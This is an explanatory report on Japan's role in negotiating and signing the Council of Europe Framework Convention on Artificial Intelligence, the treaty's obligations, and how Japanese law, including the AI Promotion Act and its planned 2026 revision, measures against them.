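# Japan and the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence

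## How Japan helped negotiate the Convention and came to sign it

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the first binding international treaty on AI. States that join it must keep the AI activities of their public authorities consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must address the risks that private companies create. Japan took part in the negotiations from 2022 and signed the Convention in Paris on 11 February 2025. As of June 2026 it had not ratified the Convention, so the treaty's duties do not yet bind Japan.

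A government signs a treaty to show that it intends to join, and consents to be bound when it later ratifies. Between the two steps, the general law of treaties requires only that the signatory do nothing to defeat the treaty's purpose. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs distinguishes the two steps in its one-page summary, *人工知能と人権、民主主義及び法の支配に関する欧州評議会枠組条約（仮称）* (2025). The Convention takes effect only after five signatories, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, have consented to be bound. For a signatory that consents after that, the Convention applies from the first day of the month following a three-month waiting period.

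### An observer in Strasbourg

The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 states, founded in 1949 and based in Strasbourg, that works for human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It is separate from the European Union, though all 27 EU states belong to it, along with others such as the United Kingdom, Turkey and Ukraine. It expelled Russia in March 2022. The EU pursues political and economic integration and makes law for its members, whereas the Council of Europe works largely through treaties that states are free to join. It has drawn up more than 200 of these. The European Court of Human Rights is part of the Council.

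Five non-members have observer status at the Council of Europe: Japan, the United States, Canada, Mexico and the Holy See. Observers can send experts to help draft a treaty, speak in meetings and submit written comments, but they cannot vote. *欧州評議会AIに関する委員会（CAI）AI条約交渉の概要*, a briefing by Iwaki, a consul at Japan's consulate-general in Strasbourg, explains how Japan fills this role. The consul-general also serves as permanent observer, with the rank of ambassador. Hiroyuki Uchida held both posts in early 2025, according to the Council of Europe (2025). Japan also pays for some of the Council's projects, and before the AI negotiations it had joined three of its treaties, on the transfer of prisoners (2003), cybercrime (2012) and mutual help in tax matters (2013).

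Yoichi Iida, a senior policy official at the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, which oversees telecommunications, represented Japan in the AI talks. The consulate-general followed the talks on site and briefed audiences in Japan.

### From feasibility study to treaty text

The project began in May 2019, when the Committee of Ministers, the Council's decision-making body of foreign ministers, called for a study of whether a legal framework for AI was feasible. A preparatory body, the Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI), worked on this from September 2019 until the end of 2021. Japan was an observer there too. One of CAHAI's first reports, in December 2020, included case studies of Japan, Israel and Mexico (Hoxtell, *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, 2025).

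The committee's feasibility study, published the same month, made the case for a framework convention. An ordinary convention imposes fairly concrete duties and may give rights to individuals. A framework convention is just as binding but sets broad principles and leaves each state considerable discretion over how to carry them out. According to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Stoyanova, 2025), the study favoured this form because detailed rules for AI might be premature, states would be more willing to accept general ones, and rigid regulation might obstruct innovation.

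The elements the preparatory committee proposed in December 2021 were stricter than what followed. According to Iwaki's summary, the committee sorted uses of AI into low, high and unacceptable risk, put mass surveillance and social scoring in the unacceptable category, and proposed barring such uses until someone had confirmed they were safe.

The Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), which wrote the Convention, first met in April 2022 under a Swiss chair, Thomas Schneider. Fifty-two states took part at first. The 46 members of the Council of Europe had votes, while Israel and the five observer states, including Japan, did not. Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, Peru and Uruguay joined later. In June 2022 the ministers told the committee to write a text that favoured innovation and was open to non-members. Japan's lack of a vote mattered less than it might have, because a treaty meant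 to reach beyond Europe needed signatures from outside it.

The EU states held 27 of the 46 votes, and the European Commission negotiated for all 27. Iwaki therefore told his Japanese audience that the EU's wishes would sway the whole negotiation. The Commission received its mandate only in November 2022, and until then it was in no hurry, because the EU was still working on its AI Act. Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, drawing on the news outlet Euractiv, describes an August 2022 letter in which the Commission told EU governments not to engage further. Hoxtell's study, based partly on interviews, also found that Commission officials deliberately slowed the talks. Serious bargaining started in the spring of 2023.

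Japan had already commented in writing on the chair's first text, the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy* (2022), dated 30 June. The secretariat gathered the reactions that September in the Council of Europe's *Compilation of Comments on the Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a restricted document that Statewatch later published. Japan is the only observer state in it, and its comments fill less than a page. Japan called the scope "unclear and too broad". It doubted that anyone could separate defence uses from others at the design stage, since AI is generally dual-use, and it asked how "national defense" differed from the wider "national security".

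Then came a bare list of sixteen paragraphs that Japan considered "too ambitious" and doubted that states could implement. Read against the draft, the list is revealing. It includes:

- the right to have a human review an AI decision, and the option of dealing with a human instead of a machine;
- a required method for assessing risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law;
- the power to suspend or ban systems that pose unacceptable risks, and outright bans on certain kinds of social scoring and on public authorities' use of biometrics to identify people or infer their emotions;
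- everything in the article on national supervisory authorities.

Japan even listed the duty to provide a supervised environment for testing AI, which the drafters had included to encourage innovation. Japan seems to have worried about feasibility as much as about burdens on industry.

This short document is the best first-hand evidence of what Japan wanted, because most of the later bargaining took place in private. According to Statewatch, again citing Euractiv, the United States asked for a closed drafting group so that countries' positions would not become public. Japan could attend as a potential Party to the treaty, but civil society groups and the Council's Parliamentary Assembly, a body of national parliamentarians, could not. In *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy*, the Assembly's rapporteur on the treaty, Ævarsdóttir (2024), complained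 that some final compromises reached the full committee too late for meaningful debate. When Stoyanova asked the secretariat about the preparatory papers, it replied in April 2025 that states' positions were not publicly accessible.

A revised zero draft, published in February 2023, differed little from the first. In Iwaki's reading, which was reassuring for Tokyo, it created no new rights specific to AI and mostly extended existing legal protections to AI, so it would require few new institutions or laws. The main change came in July, with the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights* (2023). Stoyanova shows that this version dropped the terms "AI provider", "AI user" and "AI subject". Removing them also removed the direct coverage of private actors and concrete individual rights such as human review. In October,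 *International Collaboration in AI Governance*, by the Japanese academics Ema, Ichikawa and colleagues (2023), recommended how Japan should respond to the treaty. The Council of Europe (2023) released one more draft in December, and the committee finished at its tenth meeting in March 2024, four months later than first planned.

By then, much of what Japan had called too ambitious was gone, and so were the bans. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, objected that month to the absence of any "red lines". It is impossible to tell from the public record how much of this was Japan's doing. The United States was pushing in the same direction and had far more influence, and Hoxtell reports that the Commission and many EU governments also preferred a looser text that more countries would sign.

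### The bargaining over private companies

Ævarsdóttir calls the scope the most disputed provision of the negotiation, and the hardest question was whether the treaty should cover companies. The zero draft had applied to AI "regardless of whether these activities are undertaken by public or private actors". By the final months there were two competing models. Under an opt-out, the treaty would apply to companies unless a state exempted itself from covering them. Under an opt-in, it would apply to public authorities, and each state would decide whether to extend it to companies.

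The EU wanted the opt-out. Its officials argued that a treaty that left out companies would do little about AI's effects on society. The opt-out also fitted the AI Act, which regulates both public and private bodies. The United States insisted on the opt-in, which Hoxtell traces to domestic law. Congress had passed no general AI legislation, and the Biden administration's executive order on AI applied largely to federal agencies. American negotiators could accept rules for companies only when they worked on behalf of public agencies.

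Hoxtell, citing interviews, reports that Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom supported the American position. CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption* and the Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe’s draft AI Treaty*, both from March 2024, agree, and the latter adds Israel to the group. Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024), a law firm's summary of the deadlock at the January 2024 meeting, goes further and lists Japan among the states that threatened not to sign if the treaty applied to companies. That claim deserves some caution because the summary is second-hand and counts the United Kingdom, a full member, among the observers.

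None of these accounts quotes a Japanese official. In its 2022 comments, Japan called the scope too broad, which is consistent with these accounts, but it did not ask the drafters to leave companies out. There is therefore fairly good evidence that Japan backed the opt-in, but its reasons have to be inferred. The most plausible reason is that Japan, like the United States, had no general AI statute at the time, and a treaty duty to regulate companies would have gone further than its domestic policy.

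Civil society groups thought the opt-in would severely weaken the treaty. In an open letter of March 2024, which Ævarsdóttir quotes, they said that leaving out the private sector would give companies "a blank check". The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions, an observer at the talks, pointed out that private entities develop and deploy many AI systems. Another letter, to US Secretary of State Antony Blinken, made what is probably the best argument against the American demand. It said that if parts of the treaty conflicted with US law, the United States could seek an exception for itself without asking every other country to give up safeguards they were prepared to accept.

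The negotiators instead ruled out almost all reservations and put the flexibility in the scope clause, where every Party can use it. Each Party must address the risks from private AI and declare whether it will do so by applying the Convention's own principles and obligations or by taking "other appropriate measures". The Commission secured the declaration requirement. It could concede the rest because the AI Act would bind companies in the EU regardless of the treaty's terms. The governments that favoured the compromise accepted a weaker rule so that more countries would join.

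The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe was unhappy with the compromise but did not try to stop the treaty. Its opinion passed unanimously. Agence Europe's *Parliamentary Assembly of Council of Europe votes in favour* gives the date as 18 April 2024. The opinion called the separate treatment of the private sector "a significant loophole" and urged member states to apply the Convention to companies in full. That appeal did not cover Japan, which is not a member. The Assembly hoped that regular reporting and peer pressure would influence non-members that choose the lighter option.

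### The signing in Paris

The Committee of Ministers adopted the Convention on 17 May 2024, and the final text still let each party choose how to apply it to private companies. The Council of Europe opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September, and the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and the EU were among the first to sign. Japan signed five months later, on 11 February 2025, together with Canada at the Council's Paris office during France's AI Action Summit. The Council of Europe (2025) counted eleven earlier signatories.

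The Council of Europe announced the signing without naming who signed for Japan. The senior Japanese politician on the Council's programme, *African engagement in global AI governance* (2025), was Hisashi Matsumoto, Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Foreign Affairs. He was due to make a statement at the start of a workshop on Africa's part in AI governance, just after the half-hour signing ceremony. Takuo Imagawa, the communications ministry's vice-minister for international affairs, sat on the panel that followed.

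Global Affairs Canada's *Canada signs the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) presented the Convention as a common legal framework that would strengthen global cooperation and let states benefit from AI while protecting people. A Canadian official, David Fairchild, had been more candid at a panel two months earlier, recorded in Digital Watch's *Day 0 Event #59 The 1st international treaty on AI* (2024). He said that most countries had no AI legislation, so the talks were a chance to set the baseline that national laws would later have to meet.

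Japan has explained its reasons in much less detail. Tetsushi Hirano presented its view at the same panel, but Digital Watch's summary mentions only a commitment to "human-centric AI" and the importance of international cooperation. The foreign ministry's April 2025 summary sets out the Convention's aim and main contents without explaining why Japan signed. By 2025 the text had lost most of the provisions that Japan had objected to in 2022, and it left Japan free to decide how to deal with private companies. This suggests a reason for signing, though no Japanese official has confirmed it in these documents.

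## What the Convention would require of Japan

If a state ratifies the Convention and becomes a Party, most of its domestic duties are in Articles 3 to 22 and Article 26 of the final text, which the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision on the conclusion* (2025) reproduce. Many of these articles require each Party to "adopt or maintain" measures to achieve some result. According to the explanatory report that the Council of Europe (2024) published with the treaty, existing laws count as much as new ones, and guidelines, industry agreements and court rulings can count too. Under Article 1, the measures must reflect how likely and how severe the harm would be.

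The treaty allows only one reservation, which is for federal states. Japan is not a federal state, so it would have to accept every article and look for flexibility in the wording.

### Public authorities and their contractors

The Convention uses the 2023 definition of an AI system from the OECD, of which Japan is a member. It covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Software that only follows rules written by people is not covered. Japan could define the term more precisely in its own law but could not narrow its scope. The Convention's duties apply from a system's design to its retirement, wherever the system could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

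Article 3(1)(a) would oblige Japan to apply the whole Convention to its public authorities. The drafters meant public bodies at every level, so a town hall would have the same duties as a ministry. The article also covers private actors who work on an authority's behalf, for example under a contract to provide a public service. Stoyanova notes that this matches the general law of state responsibility, under which a state answers for those who exercise its powers or follow its instructions. She expects some disputes over borderline cases, because the meaning of "public powers" is ambiguous. A privately run care home that receives public money could be one such case.

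### Two options for other private actors

For all other companies and private bodies, the negotiators compromised in Article 3(1)(b) by giving each Party a choice of options. A Party declares its choice when it signs or ratifies and can amend the declaration at any time.

One option is to apply Chapters II to VI of the Convention (Articles 4 to 22) to private actors. The state then has the same duties for a bank's credit-scoring system as for a welfare office's benefits system. The EU, which ratified the Convention on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), chose this option. It declared that it would apply those chapters to companies that sell, supply or use AI systems in the EU by implementing its AI Act, so it could meet the requirement with a law it already had. Norway made the same choice when it signed, in a single sentence that names no statute.

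The alternative is to take "other appropriate measures". According to the explanatory report, these can be administrative or voluntary and do not necessarily require new legislation. A Party must still act on the risks, not merely acknowledge them, and it may not weaken its existing human rights obligations. The drafters expected Parties that choose this option to develop their approach as their regulation of companies evolves. Ukraine chose it in May 2025. Its declaration repeats the treaty's wording without naming any measures, and no other state has objected, which suggests that a declaration needs very little detail.

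Japan has not yet chosen, and because it filed no declaration when it signed, it would have to file one when it ratifies. In October 2026 the Dutch government's treaty database listed 21 signatories for the treaty and only three declarations, from the EU, Norway and Ukraine. Bosnia and Herzegovina ratified on 28 October, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026). As of late November, the Council of Europe's list for that month showed no further step by Japan or any other state.

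Stoyanova finds the two options hard to tell apart in practice. Both require a state to address private AI and let it rely on administrative measures. Under the first, outsiders can at least check those measures against a list covering documentation, complaints, notice to users and risk management, whereas under the second they have only the treaty's general aim.

### National security, defence and research

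The final text treats national defence and national security separately but defines neither, despite Japan's question in 2022. National defence is outside the Convention altogether (Article 3(4)), because the Council of Europe's founding statute excludes it from the organisation's work.

The exemption for national security is narrower. Under Article 3(2), a Party need not apply the Convention to activities that protect its national security interests, whoever carries them out. Those activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect the country's democratic institutions. The drafters kept dual-use systems, which had also worried Japan, within the Convention to the extent that they are intended for purposes other than national security. The Convention also covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake. If the police used the same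 face-recognition system to find spies and shoplifters, the Convention would apply to the search for shoplifters.

Article 3(3) exempts research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A trial on members of the public could easily do so. Once a developer makes a system available, the system should in principle comply with the Convention, and the drafters intended this to cover its design and development too.

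### General duties and principles

Article 4 requires each Party to keep AI activities consistent with its existing human rights obligations under international and domestic law. For Japan, these include United Nations treaties such as the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, but not the European Convention on Human Rights, which Japan has not joined. Under Article 5, Parties must take measures that "seek to ensure" that nobody uses AI to undermine democratic institutions, judicial independence or access to justice. They must also seek to protect fair access to public debate and people's ability to form opinions freely. The explanatory report mentions cybersecurity against foreign interference in elections and steps against disinformation as possible measures.

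Articles 7 to 13 set out seven principles. The drafters deliberately kept them general, and Article 6 lets each Party implement them in a way that suits its legal system.

| Principle | What a Party must do | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Human dignity and autonomy (Art. 7) | Have measures to respect both wherever AI is developed or used | Which measures to use |
| Transparency and oversight (Art. 8) | Have adequate requirements for the context and risk, including for identifying AI-generated content | Whether to use labels, watermarks or other techniques, and how to weigh openness against trade secrets, privacy and security |
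| Accountability (Art. 9) | Make sure that someone answers for harm to human rights, democracy or the rule of law | Whether to rely on civil, criminal or administrative liability, or on specific duties for operators |
| Equality (Art. 10) | Uphold existing bans on discrimination and take measures aimed at overcoming inequalities | How to do this within its existing equality law |
| Privacy (Art. 11) | Protect personal data and give individuals effective safeguards | How to design its data protection rules |
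| Reliability (Art. 12) | Promote reliable systems and trust in their outputs, "as appropriate" | Whether to set quality and security requirements |
| Safe innovation (Art. 13) | Nothing firm: the treaty only encourages supervised test environments | Whether to set them up, and in what form |

The Convention's obligations vary in strength. Parties must "ensure" transparency requirements, accountability and data protection, but need only "promote" reliability. The provision on test environments, which Japan considered too ambitious in 2022, now imposes barely any duty.

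The Convention's equality obligation may require more than forbidding less favourable treatment. The drafters wrote that a Party should also work to overcome structural and historical inequalities, as far as its human rights obligations permit. They were more cautious about transparency, because even a system's developers often cannot trace how it reached a particular result. For sensitive areas such as healthcare, immigration and criminal justice, they suggested that an explanation might consist of a list of the factors the system considers.

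### Remedies for the people affected

The duties on remedies are more concrete. Under Article 14, people must have accessible and effective remedies when AI activities violate their human rights, to the extent that the state's international obligations already require remedies. Three things must exist to support this:

- records of AI systems that could significantly affect human rights, and of how people use them, which authorised bodies can obtain and which affected people can see where appropriate;
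- enough information in those records for people to contest a decision that the system made or "substantially informed";
- an effective way to complain to the competent authorities.

A Party has the most freedom in deciding when these duties apply. It judges for itself whether a system's effect on human rights is "significant" and whether the system "substantially informed" a decision. It can also limit disclosure for reasons such as public order and security. But once it accepts that the duties apply to a system, it must ensure that people have some information and somewhere to complain.

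Article 15 adds that people whose rights a system significantly affects must have effective procedural safeguards under the law that already applies. The treaty does not include a right to human review, which Japan listed in 2022 among the provisions it considered overambitious. However, the explanatory report says that safeguards should include human oversight, such as review by a person before or after the decision, when AI makes or substantially informs decisions that affect human rights.

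A Party must also "seek to ensure", as appropriate for the context, that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. The drafters thought that a chatbot on a government website would probably need a notice. They did not want to require a notice where the use of AI is obvious or where telling people would defeat the purpose of using the system, as in some police work. As Stoyanova notes, the July 2023 draft was stronger, giving people a right to know and, where appropriate, the option of dealing with a human.

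### Managing risks and considering bans

Article 16 requires measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The measures must take account of how people will use a system and how severe and likely any harm would be. They must continue throughout the system's life and include monitoring and written records. Where appropriate, they must also include consultation with the people affected and tests of the system before its first use and after significant changes. The state must seek to ensure that any harm that occurs is adequately addressed.

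The Convention has no list of high-risk systems like the one in the EU's AI Act. A Party must have some form of risk management, but it can draw up its own risk categories, leave the assessment to the organisations that build and use AI, or combine the two. It can also limit the operational work to certain types of system and require less paperwork from smaller companies.

The Convention mentions bans only in Article 16(4), which requires each Party to assess whether it needs a moratorium, a ban or some other measure for uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Each Party decides which uses those are, so Japan could make this assessment in good faith and still ban nothing. The drafters wanted states to reserve bans for unacceptable risks, consider first whether other steps could reduce the risk, and review any ban later. They also recommended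 consulting the public.

Parties must also carry out the Convention without discrimination (Article 17), take account of the needs of children and people with disabilities (18), seek public discussion of important AI questions (19) and promote digital skills (20). Under Articles 21 and 22, the Convention does not reduce existing rights, and any state may protect people more fully.

### HUDERIA, an optional method

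A state that does not want to develop its own assessment method can use HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's guidance on assessing how AI systems could affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, prepared the original proposal. The Committee of Ministers approved the general methodology in February 2025 and supporting checklists a year later. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) contains both. HUDERIA has no legal force, and the Council does not intend it as an aid to interpreting the Convention. Parties may use all, part or none of it, provided that they meet the requirements of Article 16.

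The method has four parts, which public bodies and companies can reorder or use separately:

1. *Context-based risk analysis.* A team with technical and non-technical members sets out the system's purpose, its data, the degree of human control and the people it could affect. The team then looks for features that make harm more likely in three areas: the setting in which the system will work, its design and development, and its deployment. A history of discrimination in the sector would be one such feature. Next, the team maps the possible effects on particular rights and makes a first estimate of each risk. It considers how serious the harm would be, how many people it would reach and for how long, whether anyone could reverse it, and how probable it is. Finally, in a step called triage, the team uses these results to decide how much further work the system needs. The analysis can also show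 that AI is the wrong tool for the job.
2. *Stakeholder engagement.* The team consults relevant people, as appropriate, to learn more about who could suffer harm and to check its own assumptions about the harm and possible remedies.
3. *Risk and impact assessment.* The team assesses the effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law in more detail.
4. *Mitigation plan.* The team decides how to prevent or reduce the harm and what redress to offer. In an example from Agence Europe's *Council of Europe creates new tool to assess and mitigate impact*, a recruitment system turns out to be biased against certain groups, and the plan could be to adjust the algorithm or add human checks.

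The team repeats the review when the system or its surroundings change. The checklists cover only the first part so far, and the Council was still planning guidance on who should be responsible for what.

### The oversight mechanism

Article 26 is one of the firmest provisions in the Convention. Each Party must set up or designate at least one effective mechanism to oversee compliance, and must ensure that it works independently and impartially and has the powers, expertise and resources it needs. This oversight covers all of the Convention's obligations, including the duty to address risks from private companies, whichever option the state has declared.

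Article 26 is easier to meet than the 2022 version that Japan opposed, because a state can assign oversight to existing bodies, divide it among several or create a new one. A state that uses several bodies must help them cooperate where practicable.

The standard for independence is less clear. The explanatory report calls for "a sufficient degree of distance" from the relevant parts of the executive and legislature, but accepts oversight functions located inside government bodies. A ministry unit could therefore qualify in principle, but one that reported to the officials whose AI systems it checked would be hard to defend.

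### How much the wording binds

The complaints about the missing red lines and the loophole for companies are part of a wider criticism that the text is too loose to bind anyone. Stoyanova supports part of this criticism, concluding that the concrete level of protection fell when individual rights were dropped during the drafting. A state can also avoid some of the treaty's most specific duties without openly breaking it, by deciding for itself which effects are "significant" and which uses are "incompatible" with human rights.

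The drafters reply that they never intended to create new human rights. They wanted states to apply their existing obligations to AI, and states with very different legal systems could not all do so in the same way. A state can choose its means, but under human rights law it must still achieve the required result, and it cannot use its domestic law as an excuse. Stoyanova also argues that the treaty's lack of risk categories reflects its general character and does not make its obligations less robust. A general duty can also cover harmful uses that no one thought to list.

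Some of the most permissive language, including the reference to voluntary measures, is in the explanatory report, not the treaty. The report can help with interpreting the treaty, but the Council states that the report is not authoritative. The Parties could later recommend a stricter reading, but this would not be binding either.

This defence of the treaty is stronger for European states than for Japan. Stoyanova expects the Convention's principles to influence how human rights law develops. The European Court of Human Rights often draws on other Council of Europe treaties, but it has no jurisdiction over Japan. The Convention has no court of its own, and Article 29 leaves Parties to settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. In Japan, enforcement would depend mainly on domestic courts and on whichever body the government chose under Article 26.

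## How far Japanese law already meets these duties

Japan has one general law on AI, the AI Promotion Act (Act No. 53 of 2025). The Diet, Japan's parliament, passed it in May 2025, three months after Japan signed the Convention, and it came fully into force that September. Its main purpose is to promote AI. Most of the protection the Convention requires for individuals comes from older laws on public administration, personal data and damages.

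### What the AI Promotion Act asks of companies and public bodies

Article 7 covers anyone who develops or provides AI products or services, or who uses AI in business. They should "endeavor" to use AI actively, and they "must cooperate" with national and local government measures. Cooperating is the main duty the Act places on companies, and there is no penalty for failing to do so.

The government has two main ways to influence how companies behave. Under Article 13 of the Act, it issues guidelines in line with international norms, as it did in December 2025. Under Article 16, it gathers information, analyses cases in which misuse of AI has infringed people's rights and interests, and then offers guidance or advice. It cannot use the Act to make a company answer questions or change or withdraw a system.

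In June 2026 a business federation, the Japan Association of New Economy (2026), complained that the government had allowed less than a week for comments on a draft AI plan, after a similar process for the Article 13 guidelines. The communications and economy ministries have separate AI Business Guidelines for companies. An update is due in March 2027, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI事業者ガイドライン、来年3月に更新版* (2026). The proposed changes include limiting AI agents' permissions and stopping agents when they malfunction.

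The Act encourages public bodies to use more AI. Article 4 directs the national government to promote AI in its own administration, and Article 5 makes local governments responsible for measures suited to their areas. Neither restricts how a ministry or a city may use AI to make decisions about people. Article 3(4) recognises that misuse can harm people's rights and calls for transparency and other safeguards, but it gives nobody a right to demand them. In May 2025, the Digital Agency, which leads the government's digital reforms, asked ministries in guidelines to appoint chief AI officers and check the risks of generative AI, but the guidelines do not bind cities.

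### The argument over a law without penalties

The government argued that Japan was behind in developing and using AI, and that many of its people were worried about the technology. Cabinet Office slides from November 2025 present the Act as promoting innovation and addressing risk together, on top of criminal law and industry-specific laws. The AI Strategy Council, an expert panel, and its study group had proposed this approach in their interim report of February 2025, with common guidelines for AI in general and industry laws for essential services.

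The panel feared that too much regulation would hold back innovation. Jiji Press reported in *AI事業者協力へ法整備* (2024) that the panel wanted legal regulation only where companies could not be expected to act voluntarily. But it wanted a legal basis for asking Japanese and foreign companies for information.

In October 2026 the Cabinet Office set up a working group to review the legislation. 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (2026), which draws on the official minutes, reports that some members said voluntary information-gathering under Article 16 worked in some areas but not in others. They also pointed out that Article 16 assumes harm has already happened, and that industry laws mostly regulate the use of AI, not its development or testing. The group's draft outline of 18 November says that some companies, which it does not name, had refused to cooperate with government inquiries.

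Other members defended a narrow law. They did not want an AI statute to take over risks that privacy and industry laws could handle, and they warned that companies unsure whether a rule applied to them would hold back. These concerns are reasonable for companies, but they are much weaker reasons to leave public bodies unregulated. The government could require a welfare office to test its software and keep records without restricting what private developers may build.

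### The Convention's duties and existing law

Older laws and guidelines also count toward meeting the Convention's duties, so Japan does not need to put everything into one AI statute. The table compares the main duties with Japan's current laws and guidelines.

| Duty | What Japan has | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Art. 16) | AI guidelines, and published privacy assessments for most public systems that store national ID numbers | No general legal duty on public bodies to assess, monitor and document how AI affects rights, or to consider bans |
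| Transparency (Arts. 8 and 15) | The principle in the AI Promotion Act, guidelines, and laws on access to official documents | No general duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI or when it contributed to a decision |
| Equality (Art. 10) | Article 14 of the constitution, and laws on disability and on sex discrimination at work | No general anti-discrimination statute |
| Privacy (Art. 11) | A personal data law with an independent regulator and rights to see and correct data | No specific right to an explanation of an automated decision |
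| Remedies (Arts. 14 and 15) | Administrative appeals, courts, and a constitutional right to seek damages from the state | No guarantee that a person can get records of what the AI did |
| Oversight (Art. 26) | Several bodies that each cover part of the field | No body responsible for all of the Convention's duties |

Japanese law probably matches the convention most closely on privacy. The Act on the Protection of Personal Information covers companies and public bodies, including local governments since 2023, and the Personal Information Protection Commission supervises both. The act's July 2026 amendment followed a plan that the commission had published in January. The plan proposed letting organisations use some personal data without consent to produce statistics, which can include AI development, introducing financial penalties for serious violations, and giving people more control over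 data about their faces. These changes would apply mostly to companies.

Whether guidelines are enough is a harder question. Ema and colleagues raised it in their October 2023 University of Tokyo paper, because Japan then had few binding rules on AI. They recommended that the government:

1. identify which existing laws and guidelines the treaty would affect, and negotiate actively on that basis;
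2. quickly develop workable methods for assessing AI's risks and impact;
3. start discussing the oversight mechanism immediately.

Their doubt about guidelines concerned one clause in the July 2023 draft that allowed exceptions for purposes such as public safety, health and crime prevention, but only where a state's "domestic legal system" or its international obligations "already" recognised them. If guidelines did not count as part of the legal system, Japan might have been unable to use an exception that a European state with a suitable statute could use. The paper suggested asking for different wording or the deletion of "already".

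The final Convention has no such clause, and its exemptions for national security and defence do not depend on earlier domestic law, so this problem no longer arises. On risk assessment, the paper interpreted "measures" to include non-binding ones, and the later explanatory report gives a similar interpretation. Guidelines can therefore count towards compliance, but Japan would still have to show that they work, which would be difficult if a city could ignore them without consequences.

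The first recommendation still matters even though the negotiations are over, because Japan would need the same review of its laws before ratifying. The second recommendation was to make Japan's guidelines consistent with HUDERIA, so that organisations would not have to use several methods. This would be convenient, but Japan could join without it because HUDERIA is optional.

### Who could oversee compliance

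Ema and colleagues treated the oversight mechanism as a condition of joining, a view that Article 26 of the final text supports. They offered two models. One was a new independent commission, of the kind that Japanese law allows to operate outside the ordinary ministry hierarchy. The other was an existing agency with the necessary expertise, combined with courts that would provide independence by hearing appeals against its decisions.

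A new commission would fit Article 26 most easily, provided that it had enough staff and powers. The second model is less certain to fit. Courts usually act only when someone sues and generally look at one dispute at a time, so they cannot do the routine monitoring. They also could not make up for an agency's lack of independence, because Article 26 requires the oversight mechanism itself to be independent.

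Among existing bodies, the Personal Information Protection Commission has the strongest claim to independence, but its remit is personal data, and it can give public bodies only recommendations, not orders. The Cabinet Office covers AI policy more broadly but is also responsible for promoting AI. The Japan AI Safety Institute has technical expertise but no enforcement powers. Some European countries have a national human rights institution that could take on the role, but Japan does not. The government could combine several of these bodies, but someone would still have to cover cases that involve neither personal data nor dangerous AI models.

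### A refused benefit claim

Suppose a city welfare office buys software to screen applications for public assistance, Japan's last-resort income support. The software gives one woman a low score because her work history resembles those of people who concealed income. A caseworker sees the score and rejects her application. If Japan had ratified the Convention, all of it would apply to the city, and to the software company when it acted on the city's behalf.

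Under the Public Assistance Act, the welfare office must send an applicant a written decision with reasons, normally within 14 days and at most 30. In a 1985 case about a refused passport, the Supreme Court held that reasons must show which facts and which rule led to the refusal. A letter that mentioned only a computer score would probably fail this test. But the office could write that it did not believe the applicant's statement of income and leave out the software, because no general law requires it to mention AI.

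If she suspects that the office used AI, she can ask the city for the personal data it holds about her, which should include the score if the city kept it. She can also request the software contract or manual under the city's rules on access to official documents, but the city can withhold material if releasing it would disrupt its work or reveal trade secrets. The record-keeping duty in Article 14 of the Convention requires more than these rules do, and this shortfall is probably the clearest gap in Japanese law.

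She has much better ways to challenge the refusal itself. She has three months to ask the prefectural governor to review it. An official who took no part in the original decision examines the case, and an outside board normally gives an opinion. The governor can cancel a decision that is unreasonable or unlawful. If she loses, she can appeal to the health and welfare minister or go to court. She generally has six months to sue after the governor's ruling, and the court can cancel the refusal and order the city to grant the benefit.

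This would provide the kind of human review the Convention's drafters recommended. But the reviewers can examine the score only if they know about it. To get damages under the State Redress Act, she must also show that an official acted unlawfully and at least negligently. That could be hard if the caseworker trusted software the city had approved.

Complaining about the software is harder than appealing the refusal. The Personal Information Protection Commission can inspect how the city handles her data and recommend changes. The Justice Ministry's human rights offices can investigate and mediate but cannot impose a solution. The AI Promotion Act has no complaints procedure. The government could study her case under Article 16 of the Act and advise the city, but it would not have to reply to her. If the software had wrongly given low scores to hundreds of other people, no single body would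 clearly be responsible for finding them.

### The revision outlined in November 2026

The government now plans to add binding duties to the AI Promotion Act, but for different reasons. On 27 November 2026 it presented the outline of a bill aimed largely at cyberattacks and other severe harm from advanced AI. According to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026), which republished a Jiji Press report, the government hopes to finish the bill soon and submit it to the Diet.

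The new rules would cover companies that provide advanced AI services capable of causing serious incidents and that have a certain number of users in Japan, but not people who merely use AI. Kyodo News reported these details, which the Chinese technology site IT Home relayed in *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026). The government has not yet set the exact thresholds. In its draft of 18 November, the working group said that foreign services should be included if people in Japan used them to a certain extent, and Jiji Press thought the government had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind.

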